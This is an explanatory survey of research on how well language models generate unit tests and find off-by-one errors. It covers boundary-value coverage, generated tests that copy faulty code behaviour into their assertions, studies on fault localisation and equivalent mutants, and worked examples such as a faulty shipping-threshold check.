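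A developer can also have a model write the tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured which unusual inputs such tests include. Its benchmark, ObligBench, contains 895 complex Java functions and 700 simple ones from public code. The complex functions are in the top 5 percent on at least one of two standard complexity measures. Their median length is 35 lines, compared with 3 for the simple functions.

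The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each wrote tests for all the complex functions in four ways:

- **Plain prompting:** the model sees the function and writes the tests.
- **Planning:** it first lists the behaviour, inputs and conditions to test.
- **Mutant feedback:** after planning and writing the tests, it learns which mutants they failed to detect and revises them once.
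- **Panta:** a separate tool finds paths through the code that the tests have not yet reached and asks for tests that reach them.

This produced 14,320 sets of tests, each of which the paper counts as one test. Only 72.1 percent of the sets compiled, ran successfully and contained a real check. The measurements below cover those 10,329 sets.

The evaluation method, BlindSpotEval, looks at a function's parameters and lists the kinds of value that the tests should include for each. A number should be zero in one test and negative in another. An object should be null (Java's value for "no object") at least once, and a piece of text or a list should be empty at least once. If the code compares a parameter directly with a number, as in `total >= 50`, the tests should include a value below that number, the number itself and a value above it. Boundary-Value Adequacy is the share of these kinds of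 value that the tests include:

score for one parameter = kinds of value included ÷ kinds of value that apply

The score for a set of tests is the average over the function's parameters. In a Java version of `ships_free` that accepts whole numbers, `total` has five kinds of value: negative, zero, below 50, exactly 50 and above 50. The table is based on the assumption that any value under 50 counts as below the limit and any value over 50 counts as above it.

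| Orders tested | Score | Triggers the `total > 50` fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 20, 80 | 0.4 | No |
| 49, 50, 51 | 0.6 | Yes |
| −5, 0, 20, 80 | 0.8 | No |

A higher overall score therefore doesn't always mean better protection against a particular boundary error, and the results for each kind of value are more informative. The method also takes its limits from the code, which may be wrong. If the program contains `total >= 51`, the orders −5, 0, 51 and 80 earn a full score without including 50. The method also would not require tests at the limit in `windows`, because the program calculates that limit from the length of the list and `k` rather than stating it as a number.

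Across all models and prompting methods, the tests included a negative value in only 23.8 percent of the cases where one applied, a null in 34.8 percent and an empty value in 38.8 percent. They included each Boolean value, true and false, more than 93 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that models, like people, tend to test ordinary inputs and leave out unusual ones that the code doesn't mention.

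Full branch coverage can hide a missing test input. For example, the condition `obj == null || obj.isEmpty()` is true if the text is missing or empty. An empty text makes it true and a non-empty text makes it false, so a developer can cover both branches without testing null.

The low percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The method requires a negative value for every numeric parameter, even if the function would never receive one in practice or would treat it like any other number. It also couldn't determine the value of 29.3 percent of the test arguments, for instance because the test calculated them in a complicated way, so it may have failed to count some unusual values that the tests did include.

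The researchers repeated the experiment on the 700 simple functions with GPT-5.4 and Gemma. Negative and empty values were again among the least common. Null values appeared more often than in the tests for complex functions, but only 74 parameters in the simple functions could be null.

BlindSpotEval also measures whether tests detect changes to a program's decisions, such as forcing a condition to be always true and then always false, or removing the code that handles an error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.448 for `if` conditions, 0.312 for the default case that handles values not listed elsewhere, and 0.100 for error-handling blocks. This measure would not reveal the fault in `ships_free`, because tests with orders of 20 and 80 would detect a condition that is always true or always false. A third measure covers how well the tests check results, which matters only once a test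 has reached the error.

### Inputs exactly at the limit

The results for limits written in the code are the most relevant to off-by-one errors. The table shows how often the tests included the exact limit, in percent.

| Model | Plain prompting | Panta | Mutant feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 50 | 50 | 88 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46 | 57 | 88 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20 | 46 | 100 |

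With plain prompting, the tests included the exact limit in at most half of cases. They more often included values above or below it. GPT-5.4's tests included a value above the limit in every case, a value below it in 64 percent of cases and the limit itself in 50 percent. At least some of its tests were therefore like the orders of 20 and 80, with inputs on both sides of the limit or well past it but none exactly on it.

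Panta, which looks for untested paths, did about as well as plain prompting, except with Qwen. This fits the argument about coverage, since tests can reach every path without using the exact limit. Mutant feedback did much better. PIT, the tool that made the mutants, normally changes `>=` to `>` in some of them, and the only whole-number input that can expose that change in `ships_free` is 50. Telling a model that this mutant survived gives it a strong hint about what to test next.

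Feedback accounts for only part of the improvement, because the method also includes planning. Planning alone raised the share from 50 to 95 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 50 to 80 percent for Gemini. For Gemma, it raised the share only from 46 to 56 percent, and most of the improvement came with the feedback.

Shi and colleagues conclude that coverage of limits found in the code was "near-ceiling across all models and strategies". Their figures support this for mutant feedback, but not for plain prompting or Panta. They appear to have grouped the exact limit with easier categories, such as the values above it, when summarizing.

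For some models, the percentages must also rest on few cases. Negative, null and empty values make up 17,200 of the study's 22,752 cases. The other 5,552 include Booleans, zeros and text comparisons as well as numeric limits, and the paper doesn't count the limits separately. With plain prompting, Qwen's tests included a value below the limit in 60 percent of cases, the limit itself in 20 percent and a value above it in 40 percent. As few as five cases could produce these percentages. The number of usable tests also varied between methods, so the columns don't compare exactly the same functions. The large difference between plain prompting and mutant feedback appears for all four models, so it is more believable than any single percentage in the table.

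### Asking a model for boundary values

A simpler approach is to ask for boundary values in the prompt. Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, tried this with GPT-4o on eight C programs of 25 to 182 lines. They put 18 to 34 faults into each program, including off-by-one errors and wrong comparison operators. They asked the model for either "test inputs" or "boundary value test inputs", and ran each prompt three times.

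When GPT-4o could choose the number of inputs, asking for boundary values exposed more faults in only three of the eight programs. When the researchers asked for exactly 50 inputs, they found no significant difference. On average across the eight programs, those 50 boundary inputs exposed 78 percent of the faults, compared with 82 percent for ordinary inputs and 48 percent for random ones. GPT-4o was thus much better than chance at choosing inputs, but asking for boundary values helped little. The researchers noticed that it already included some boundary values when they asked for ordinary tests, and that it didn't fully work out the limits when they asked for boundary tests.

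The boundary prompt did particularly badly on a program for avoiding aircraft collisions, which takes 12 inputs. When GPT-4o chose the number of test inputs, the boundary tests ran 58 percent of the program's statements, compared with 87 to 92 percent for the ordinary tests. Extreme values for several inputs at once may have made an early check fail, so the rest of the program never ran. A test can reach a limit deep inside a program only if its other inputs are ordinary enough to pass the earlier checks.

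This experiment counts a fault as exposed if any input makes the program follow a different path from the original, even if the output is the same, which is slightly different from triggering as defined earlier. It also combines all fault types, so the averages don't show how well either prompt worked for off-by-one errors alone.

Newer models seem to benefit more from being asked about edge cases. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for eight short Python tasks, and 30 of the programs were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the same number of tests for a task under each of three prompts:

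| Information in the prompt | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| Task description | 0 of 30 |
| Task description and a request to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 of 30 |
| Task description and a list of the exact rules | 30 of 30 |

Most of these faults were missing checks for invalid inputs, not off-by-one errors, but one involved a length limit. The function shortens a text to `max_len` characters, including one for an ellipsis, so the program keeps `text[:max_len-1]`. If `max_len` is 0, this becomes `text[:-1]`, which in Python means everything except the last character, so the program returns almost the whole text instead of reporting an error. Tests written in response to the request to test edge cases caught this fault in four of six programs.

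It is uncertain exactly how much that request helps. When the researchers repeated the test-writing through a different service, the same model with the same kind of request caught all 30. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, caught only half. The rules gave a more consistent result because they specified which limits existed and what should happen there.

Extra rules made no such difference on 24 HumanEval tasks, whose descriptions are already fairly complete. Five newer models wrote 360 programs for these tasks, of which 22 were faulty, and each model then tested its own programs. Their tests caught 14 of the 22 when the prompt asked them to test edge cases and 13 when it included a list of rules. Only the tests by GPT-5.3-codex and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught any. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only seven faulty programs between them, but their tests caught none.

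Among the latest models, too, skill at writing programs doesn't guarantee skill at testing them. On engineering calculations in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.1 for writing functions and 49.9 for writing tests, while GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4 and 82.6. The scores cover tests in general, so they don't show which model is better at finding boundary errors.

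One of the faults in the HumanEval experiment was a true off-by-one error. The task is to count the even and odd palindromes from 1 to `n`, numbers such as 7 or 121 that read the same in both directions. The program used `range(1, n)`, which leaves out `n`. The result is therefore wrong only if `n` is a palindrome, although Haeri and Ghelichi describe this as an error that any test running the code would catch. There are 108 palindromes between 1 and 1,000, so the fault's difficulty, the share of inputs that do not trigger it, is about 0.89. Ten random values of `n` would trigger it about 68 percent of the time. Round numbers that a tester might try, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, do not trigger it.

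## Why a test can reach the error and still pass

An order of exactly 50 triggers the fault in `ships_free`, but a test with that input fails only if it expects the right result. Suppose a developer asks a model to write tests for the faulty function. The model reads `if total > 50`, works out that an order of 50 gives `False`, and writes:

```
def test_order_of_50():
    assert ships_free(50) == False
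```

Under the shop's rule, the expected value should be `True`. The test uses the only whole-number input that can expose the fault, but it asserts the same wrong answer that the program returns, so it passes. A reviewer might find the test reassuring because it covers the exact limit.

The same thing can happen with `windows`. A model that works through the faulty loop may write a test expecting AB, BC and CD for the letters A to E. Almost any input triggers that fault, so the choice of input isn't the problem here. The table shows how four possible tests of `ships_free` behave before and after the fix.

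| Test | Faulty code | Fixed code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ships_free(50) == True` | Fails | Passes | Detects the fault |
| `ships_free(50) == False` | Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault |
| `ships_free(80) == True` | Passes | Passes | Can't tell the versions apart |
| `ships_free(80) == False` | Fails | Fails | Is itself wrong |

A test that expects the faulty result can be worse than no test, because it fails when a developer corrects `>` to `>=`. The developer then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

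Some tests deliberately copy a program's current behaviour. Developers use regression tests to notice when a later change alters something that used to work, and older tools such as EvoSuite write them by running a program and recording its results. This is useful if the program is correct at the time, but otherwise the tool records the fault as the expected result.

### Faults triggered but not detected

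Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured triggering and detection separately on faulty programs written by models. For a faulty program *f*, a correct program *p*, a test *t* and a set of tests *T*, they use these definitions:

triggered(*f*, *t*) ⇔ output(*f*, *t*) ≠ output(*p*, *t*)

detected(*f*, *t*) ⇔ triggered(*f*, *t*) and output(*f*, *t*) ≠ oracle(*t*)

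difficulty(*f*, *T*) = 1 − (tests in *T* that trigger *f*) ÷ (all tests in *T*)

A set of tests triggers or detects a fault if at least one of its tests does.

The definition of detection includes some tests whose oracle is wrong. A test of `windows` that expected a list matching neither the faulty nor the correct output would count as detecting the fault, because it would fail on the faulty code.

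The study used five models: two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model wrote ten Python programs from the original description of every task in four benchmarks and ten more from a version that researchers had deliberately made unclear or incomplete, for a total of 233,300 programs. Hamidi and colleagues compared the programs' outputs with those of the reference solutions, using the benchmarks' tests and extra tests that a model wrote to expose differences. They found that 73,785 of the programs, or 32 percent, were faulty.

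They then removed 43,272 programs in which more than a quarter of the tests triggered the fault (a difficulty below 0.75). From the rest, they kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, which left 6,066. The difficulty cutoff would have kept a fault as hard to trigger as the one in `ships_free` but removed one like the fault in `windows`.

Models wrote about 60,600 tests for these 6,066 programs, or ten per program. To imitate a tester working towards a coverage goal, the researchers drew tests at random and kept each one that increased coverage, until the chosen tests covered as much as all the tests together. They repeated this 100 times per program for each of three goals: statement coverage (the share of a program's statements that the tests run), branch coverage, and the share of mutants detected.

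| Goal for choosing tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutants detected | 32.2% | 1.8% |

These are averages over 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the smallest benchmark, with 91 faults, counts as much as the largest, with 3,925. Giving each fault equal weight raises the triggering rates to between 37 and 44 percent and leaves detection below 2 percent.

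The gap between faults triggered and faults detected was widest for GPT-5-mini. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software libraries, tests chosen for branch coverage triggered 81.4 percent of its faults and detected 0.7 percent. On HumanEval, they triggered 45 percent and detected none.

Under the study's definitions, a test that triggers a fault without detecting it must pass despite the faulty output. Its check may require that exact wrong value, as in the copied test above, or may be too weak, for example if it only confirms that the function returns a list. The rates alone don't show how often each happened.

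Hamidi and colleagues measured how much seeing the code contributed to missed faults. They took the tests that had triggered a fault, removed the expected results, and had a model write new ones from the task description without seeing the code. In the test sets chosen to detect mutants, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, from under 2 percent to over 8. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0 to 28.6 percent. The tests still missed most of the faults, even though their inputs were known to trigger them.

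The 6.6-point figure is less certain than it looks. For the test sets chosen for statement and branch coverage, detection rates were identical in nearly every case before and after the researchers changed the expected results. The paper attributes this to the unchanged inputs. But the inputs were also unchanged in the sets chosen to detect mutants, and detection depends on the expected result. The lack of improvement is hard to explain, and it leaves some doubt about how they applied the new expected results.

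### What the low detection rate covers

The researchers removed more than half of the faulty programs for being too easy, and about 16 percent of all the faulty programs failed on more than 99 percent of the tests. The calculation therefore left out many ordinary mistakes, so the study doesn't show that generated tests miss 98 percent of the faults in generated code.

Half of the task descriptions were also deliberately defective, and the hardest of up to 20 programs per task is likely to be atypical. GPT-5-mini contributed a hard fault for 84 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, which is a lot for short exercises that good models usually solve. Some of these faults are probably differences from the reference solution on points the original task doesn't settle, such as what to return for an invalid input. In such cases, no tester could work out the reference solution's answer from the description, so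 a perfect score wasn't possible.

Most of the models were also small, and the programs were standalone Python functions. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may choose expected results more carefully.

### Whether mutants resemble models' mistakes

Testers use mutants, which are small deliberate changes to a program, because tests that detect them also tend to detect real mistakes. Earlier research found this link in programs written by people, but Hamidi and colleagues conclude that models make a different kind of mistake and that the link doesn't hold for their faults. The test sets chosen to detect mutants detected as many as the full collection of tests did, but triggered only about a third of the faults, no more than the sets chosen for coverage.

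This result is evidence against the assumption that most LLM faults are boundary slips. In the faulty `ships_free`, a standard mutant changes `total > 50` to `total >= 50`, which makes the program correct. Any test set that detects this mutant therefore also triggers the fault. If most of the 6,066 faults were like this one, tests chosen to detect mutants should have triggered many more of them. The result also agrees with the classifications described earlier, in which related errors were a minority of mistakes.

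This evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers inferred their conclusion from the triggering rates and don't report comparing the faults with mutants one by one. The chosen tests also could be no better than the roughly ten tests they came from. If none of those used an order of 50, both the mutant and the fault would survive. Generated tests often leave out such inputs. In Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-4, tests chosen to detect mutants did better than tests chosen for branch coverage, so mutants probably resembled at least some of that model's mistakes.

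### How seeing the code changes the expected result

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested the effect of visible code more directly, using the same five models. They collected programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of a benchmark's tests, and kept the hardest one for each task. The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, the faulty code alone, or both.

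In another version of the experiment, the model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the program, as happens when a user asks a chatbot for a function and then for tests. The researchers inserted the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer to compare every method on the same faults. The table shows how much lower the detection rate was, in percentage points, than for tests written from the description alone.

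| Model | Description and code | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Overall, tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, while tests written by models that had seen the faulty code detected about 14 percent. Tests based on both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more than tests based on the code alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model.

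The tests based on the description detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. Their advantage must therefore have come from better expected results, not better inputs. The amount of testing doesn't explain it either. The tests from every method ran most of the code, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to question and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789 instead of 4,374 but detected fewer faults. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code before writing tests didn't help.

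A detection rate of 14 percent is still far above the 1 to 2 percent that Hamidi and colleagues found with the same models. Part of the difference arises because Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that at most a quarter of the tests triggered. The test-writing tool may also have contributed. Both studies used LLM-Plain, a simple tool that asks a model to correct its invalid tests. Konstantinou and colleagues changed this step to repair only tests that didn't compile, but Hamidi and colleagues used the default settings. If the default step also changes tests that fail, it would make some correct tests expect the faulty behavior.

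### Judging an assertion against faulty code

A model that judges someone else's test faces the same problem. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed models a Java method and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. Their study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, which they have since extended, used code from 24 projects and created the faulty versions by mutation. The table shows how often each model accepted a correct assertion when given the whole class and its documentation.

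| Model | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini (added later) | 92.5% | 65.4% |

The assertions were correct in both columns, so a model that judged them by the intended behaviour would have scored about the same in each. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with correct code and also had the largest drop with faulty code. A model that reads code well is presumably better at detecting conflicts between an assertion and the code, which is a disadvantage when the code is wrong. But GPT-5-mini still accepted about two thirds of the correct assertions paired with faulty code, so it wasn't judging them by the code alone.

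The models also rejected most incorrect assertions, even when the code was faulty. However, the researchers hadn't chosen those assertions to match the faulty output, and an assertion that is wrong in some other way conflicts with the code as well as with the intended behavior. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would reject `ships_free(50) == False` after reading `total > 50`.

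When the researchers replaced descriptive names in developer-written tests, such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, with `test0`, and variable names with `var0`, `var1` and so on, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 47.1 percent. A name can contain part of the specification. For example, from a test called `order_of_exactly_50_ships_free`, a model could infer the expected behavior even if the function were wrong. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did little to change how it judged the assertions.

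These faults were artificial, but copying also occurs with real ones. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 Java methods with real bugs from Defects4J. Eleven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote separate tests for the buggy and fixed versions of each method, more than 100,000 tests in all.

In one example, a function should return true if two pieces of text have the same contents. The buggy version returns false when comparing "abc" stored as an ordinary string with the same text stored in a `StringBuilder`, another Java type for text. A model wrote a test expecting true when given the fixed code, but a test expecting false when given the buggy code with the same instructions.

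Zhao and colleagues also asked whether coverage indicates how many bugs the tests will find. For tests written from fixed code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage generally detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. For tests written from buggy code, all the correlations were weak. Running more of a faulty program helps little if the tests pass on its incorrect behavior. They also point out that the usual mutation score doesn't work here because it requires tests that pass on the original program, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

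### What happens to copied tests later

If a developer accepts a copied test, it may stay in the project for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, simulated this with 145 past pull requests from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They made 60,780 mutants of the code around the changes, partly by replacing comparison operators and constants. They kept the mutants that the project's own tests missed but that a model could detect with at least one test when it saw both versions.

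The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the diff, and the model wrote a test for the changed lines. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code. The results fall into the same four groups as the `ships_free` tests above.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
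| Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that detected one. The researchers acknowledge that their method makes some of this difference inevitable, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had up to six turns to revise a test until it passed on the faulty code. A test that detected the fault could remain only if the model ran out of turns. Many test-writing tools also revise tests until they pass, and they would normally discard a test that still failed.

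A fairer measure of copying counts only the tests that passed on the faulty code. Of these, 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas enforced the fault by failing on the correct code. The others passed on both versions because they didn't reach the error or didn't check its effect.

In one SciPy example, the mutation reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. Between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests required an error of some kind, which suggests that a model will treat even a crash as intended behaviour if the code appears to require it.

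Charoosaei and colleagues then applied the same faults to later versions of each project. In the last version, up to 49 pull requests later, 83 to 91 percent of the 2,480 fault-enforcing tests they followed still passed only when the fault was present. Nearly all the rest dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code. When the researchers combined up to 24 faults in one codebase, the extra faults almost never caused a test to fail if it had passed with its own fault alone.

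It isn't surprising that the tests lasted, because the simulation had no developer who might notice and correct them. The more informative result is that other tests rarely conflicted with them. At some point in the later history, a test written by the project's developers would have caught the fault in 36 percent of the SciPy cases, but in only 6 percent of the Qiskit cases and 8 percent of the pandas cases.

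The faults were artificial, and the study doesn't report boundary changes separately. It also used only one fairly small model. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that larger models might enforce more faults because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test this.

### When generated tests find real bugs

Some studies have found that models can write correct expected results for faulty code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects (69 percent), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5 (17 percent). A test counted as detecting a bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one, so a test whose expected result was copied from the buggy code's output would not have counted.

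The model had much more information than the people who wrote the existing tests. Its prompt could include a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, which shows the faulty lines next to the corrected ones. The people had written their tests before the bug was found, or without reference to it. Existing tests are also likely to miss a bug that remained in a project, because developers tend to fix the bugs their tests catch.

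One function in the study converts subtitle times to seconds. The human-written test used ordinary values such as "3.5" and "7s", an empty string, and "abc". A model that already had information about the bug wrote a test that used ".5s" and expected 0.5, and it predicted in a comment that the buggy version would return nothing.

Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this difference and present the result as a reason to generate tests when fixing a known bug. The result doesn't contradict the evidence on copying, because the model didn't have to infer the right answer from faulty code alone. The study confirms that coverage is a poor guide to detection. Across all 52 tasks, the human tests ran 84.8 percent of the lines and the generated tests ran 88.5 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

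*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) also found that oracles can match the intended behaviour instead of the code's actual behaviour. For ten real Java bugs, the researchers wrote a plain statement of the required behaviour, based on what the fix had changed. Oracles from five models agreed more closely with this statement than with the program. However, the sample is small, and a requirement taken from the fix covers exactly the case the program got wrong, which real specifications often leave out.

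Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, provide the strongest evidence that models don't simply copy the code's behavior into their assertions, because their models saw only the buggy version. They took 36 real Java bugs, removed the assertions from a test known to expose each one, and asked GPT-4o mini and the older code model StarCoder to fill them in, without mentioning a bug. When the models saw the whole buggy class, 53.6 percent of their attempts produced a test that failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

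Part of the explanation may be that faulty code often comes with a correct description of what it should do. In the paper's example, a function should make an independent copy of a set of rules, but changes to the original also affect the copy. The comment above the function still describes it as a "deep copy", meaning an independent one. The test also adds a rule to the original after copying it, which makes little sense except as a check that the copy stays the same. A test containing only the call `ships_free(50)` doesn't indicate the intended result, so a model would need a comment or description that mentions orders of 50 or more.

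The results also suggest that the buggy code misled the models. When the prompt included none of the program's code, 49.4 percent of their attempts compiled and 40.7 percent were correct, or about 83 percent of those that compiled. When Bodicoat and colleagues added the buggy method to the prompt, 59.2 percent compiled, but the share that was correct stayed at about 40 percent, or only 68 percent of those that compiled. The extra attempts that compiled may have involved harder bugs, so copying isn't the only possible reason for the drop.

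## How well models find these errors by reading code

Someone who knows that orders of 50 or more ship free can find the fault in `if total > 50` without running the program. Developers also ask models to read code in this way, which can mean any of three tasks:

- saying whether a piece of code is faulty
- pointing to the faulty line in a program that doesn't work
- telling whether two versions of a program behave alike

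Comparing two versions doesn't require the shop's rule, because `total > 50` and `total >= 50` give different results for an order of 50 whatever the rule is. Finding the faulty line and judging unmarked code do require it. Finding the faulty line is easier in one respect, because the code is known to contain an error. A model judging unmarked code can also report an error in correct code.

### A detector for off-by-one errors

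In 2021, Sellik and colleagues built a neural network to predict whether a Java method contained an off-by-one error. It is tiny and old by 2026 standards, but its results illustrate a problem that affects any detector of rare faults.

The researchers trained it on about 1.6 million methods, half of them unchanged and half with one comparison altered. The network represents each method as a set of paths through its syntax tree, the branching structure that a compiler builds from code. On new methods, half of them faulty, it flagged 84.8 percent of the faulty ones (its recall), and 85.2 percent of its warnings were right (its precision). It therefore also flagged about 15 percent of the correct methods.

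In real code, fewer than half of methods are faulty. Suppose that 1 percent of methods contain an off-by-one error and that the detector flags the same shares as before. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 methods.

| | Faulty methods | Correct methods |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 85 | 1,455 |
| No warning | 15 | 8,445 |

Only 85 of the 1,540 warnings, or about 5 percent, would be right. The detector is no worse than before, but there are now 99 correct methods for every faulty one, and each is a chance for a false alarm. In general, if *b* is the share of methods that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct methods that the detector flags, then:

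share of warnings that are right = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With one faulty method for every ten correct ones, the formula gives a precision of 37 percent, and Sellik and colleagues measured 36 percent. When they retrained the network on code with that ratio, its precision rose to 83 percent but its recall fell to 42 percent. If 1 percent of methods were faulty, about a third of the retrained network's warnings would be right, and it would miss more than half of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that the real share of faulty methods is unknown.

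They also collected 41 real off-by-one bugs from popular Java projects. The original network flagged 19 of the faulty methods, but also 15 of the 41 corrected versions. If 1 percent of methods were faulty, only 1.3 percent of its warnings would be right at those rates, barely better than choosing methods at random. Ordinary correct code may be easier to judge than these corrected versions, since a programmer had already got each of them wrong. Three widely used static analysers, including SpotBugs, found none of the 41 bugs.

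In a final test, the network searched the payments company Adyen's code, which has more than 200,000 methods. None of its 36 high-confidence warnings pointed to a bug. Developers agreed that seven of the flagged methods were badly written. Four of these had a loop that started at 1 and repeatedly used `i - 1`, which is correct but unusual.

The detector seems to have learned what code normally looks like. It also tended to raise false alarms about `>=` and `<=`, which were less common than `>` and `<` in its training data. It would therefore be more likely to flag `total >= 50` than `total > 50`, even though the shop's rule requires `>=`. Its input contained only the method, not the rule.

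### Pointing to the faulty line

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, gave ten LLMs faulty programs with descriptions of their tasks, told them that each program produced wrong output, and asked for the faulty line. They started with 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines and inserted four kinds of fault. The off-by-one faults changed the range of a loop, for example from `range(n)` to `range(n+1)`. The table shows the percentage of these off-by-one faults for which each of six models named the right line.

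| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 19.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 17.5 | 4.2 |

The Java scores are less reliable than they look. All ten models' scores are multiples of 1/24, so there may have been only 24 Java tasks with an off-by-one fault. In Python, the best model found only 45 percent of the faults, even though it was told that each program had one. That still shows real skill, because the programs averaged 250 lines and a random guess would almost never be right. However, the researchers dropped any task that no model could solve, because its description might have been inadequate, and this raised every model's score.

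They then took programs in which a model had located the fault and edited them without changing their behavior, by renaming variables, replacing comments, adding code that never runs, or reordering functions. After these edits, the models failed to locate the same fault in 78 percent of cases.

One example is a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The inserted fault made a loop end at `n-1` instead of `n`, so the diagonal check stopped one row early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it. The researchers then renamed `board` to `final_result`, gave the main function a misleading name, and added a comment that the checking function counts queens. The model then misidentified the fault as a harmless line that adds a solution to the list.

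The 78 percent figure probably overstates how fragile the models are. Some of the new names and comments were deliberately misleading and might confuse a person too. The researchers also retested only faults that a model had already located once. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model might have missed a few of the faults on a second try even if the program hadn't changed.

Neither objection fully explains why reordering the functions lowered accuracy, since reordering adds nothing misleading. In the Java programs, that edit alone reduced accuracy by 83 percent. The position of a fault also mattered. Of the faults that models located, 56 percent were in the first quarter of the program and only 6 percent were in the last. As with predicting a program's output, how well models find faults depends partly on features that don't affect what the code does.

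### Telling two versions apart

A mutant that behaves exactly like the original program is called an equivalent mutant. If `total` is always a whole number, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` produces an equivalent mutant, but changing it to `total > 50` does not. Testers want to discard equivalent mutants because no test can expose them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognize them on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs of C functions.

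When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 whether two versions were equivalent, its results were close to chance. Its recall, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, was 53.8 percent in Java and 51.4 percent in C, while giving the same answer every time would score 50 percent. Much smaller models did better after training on half of the pairs. UniXCoder averaged 81.8 percent in Java, and CodeT5+ averaged 92.3 percent in C. But the pairs come from only 37 programs and were split at random, so the trained models had probably seen other mutants of the programs they were tested on.

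Shu and colleagues examined 129 wrong answers. In 33 of them, the mutant replaced a comparison operator with one that is true for some of the same values. For example, one mutant of a program for avoiding aircraft collisions changed `>=` to `==` in `Cur_Vertical_Sep >= MINSEP`. Both conditions are true when the two values are equal, but only the original is true when the separation is larger. The operators `>` and `>=` also overlap, and they are even easier to confuse because they differ only when the two values are equal.

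In another 32 cases, the model overlooked something that earlier lines had established about a variable. The same oversight can lead a model to misjudge a boundary change. If earlier code has already rejected every order of exactly 50, changing `>` to `>=` in a later comparison with 50 has no effect.

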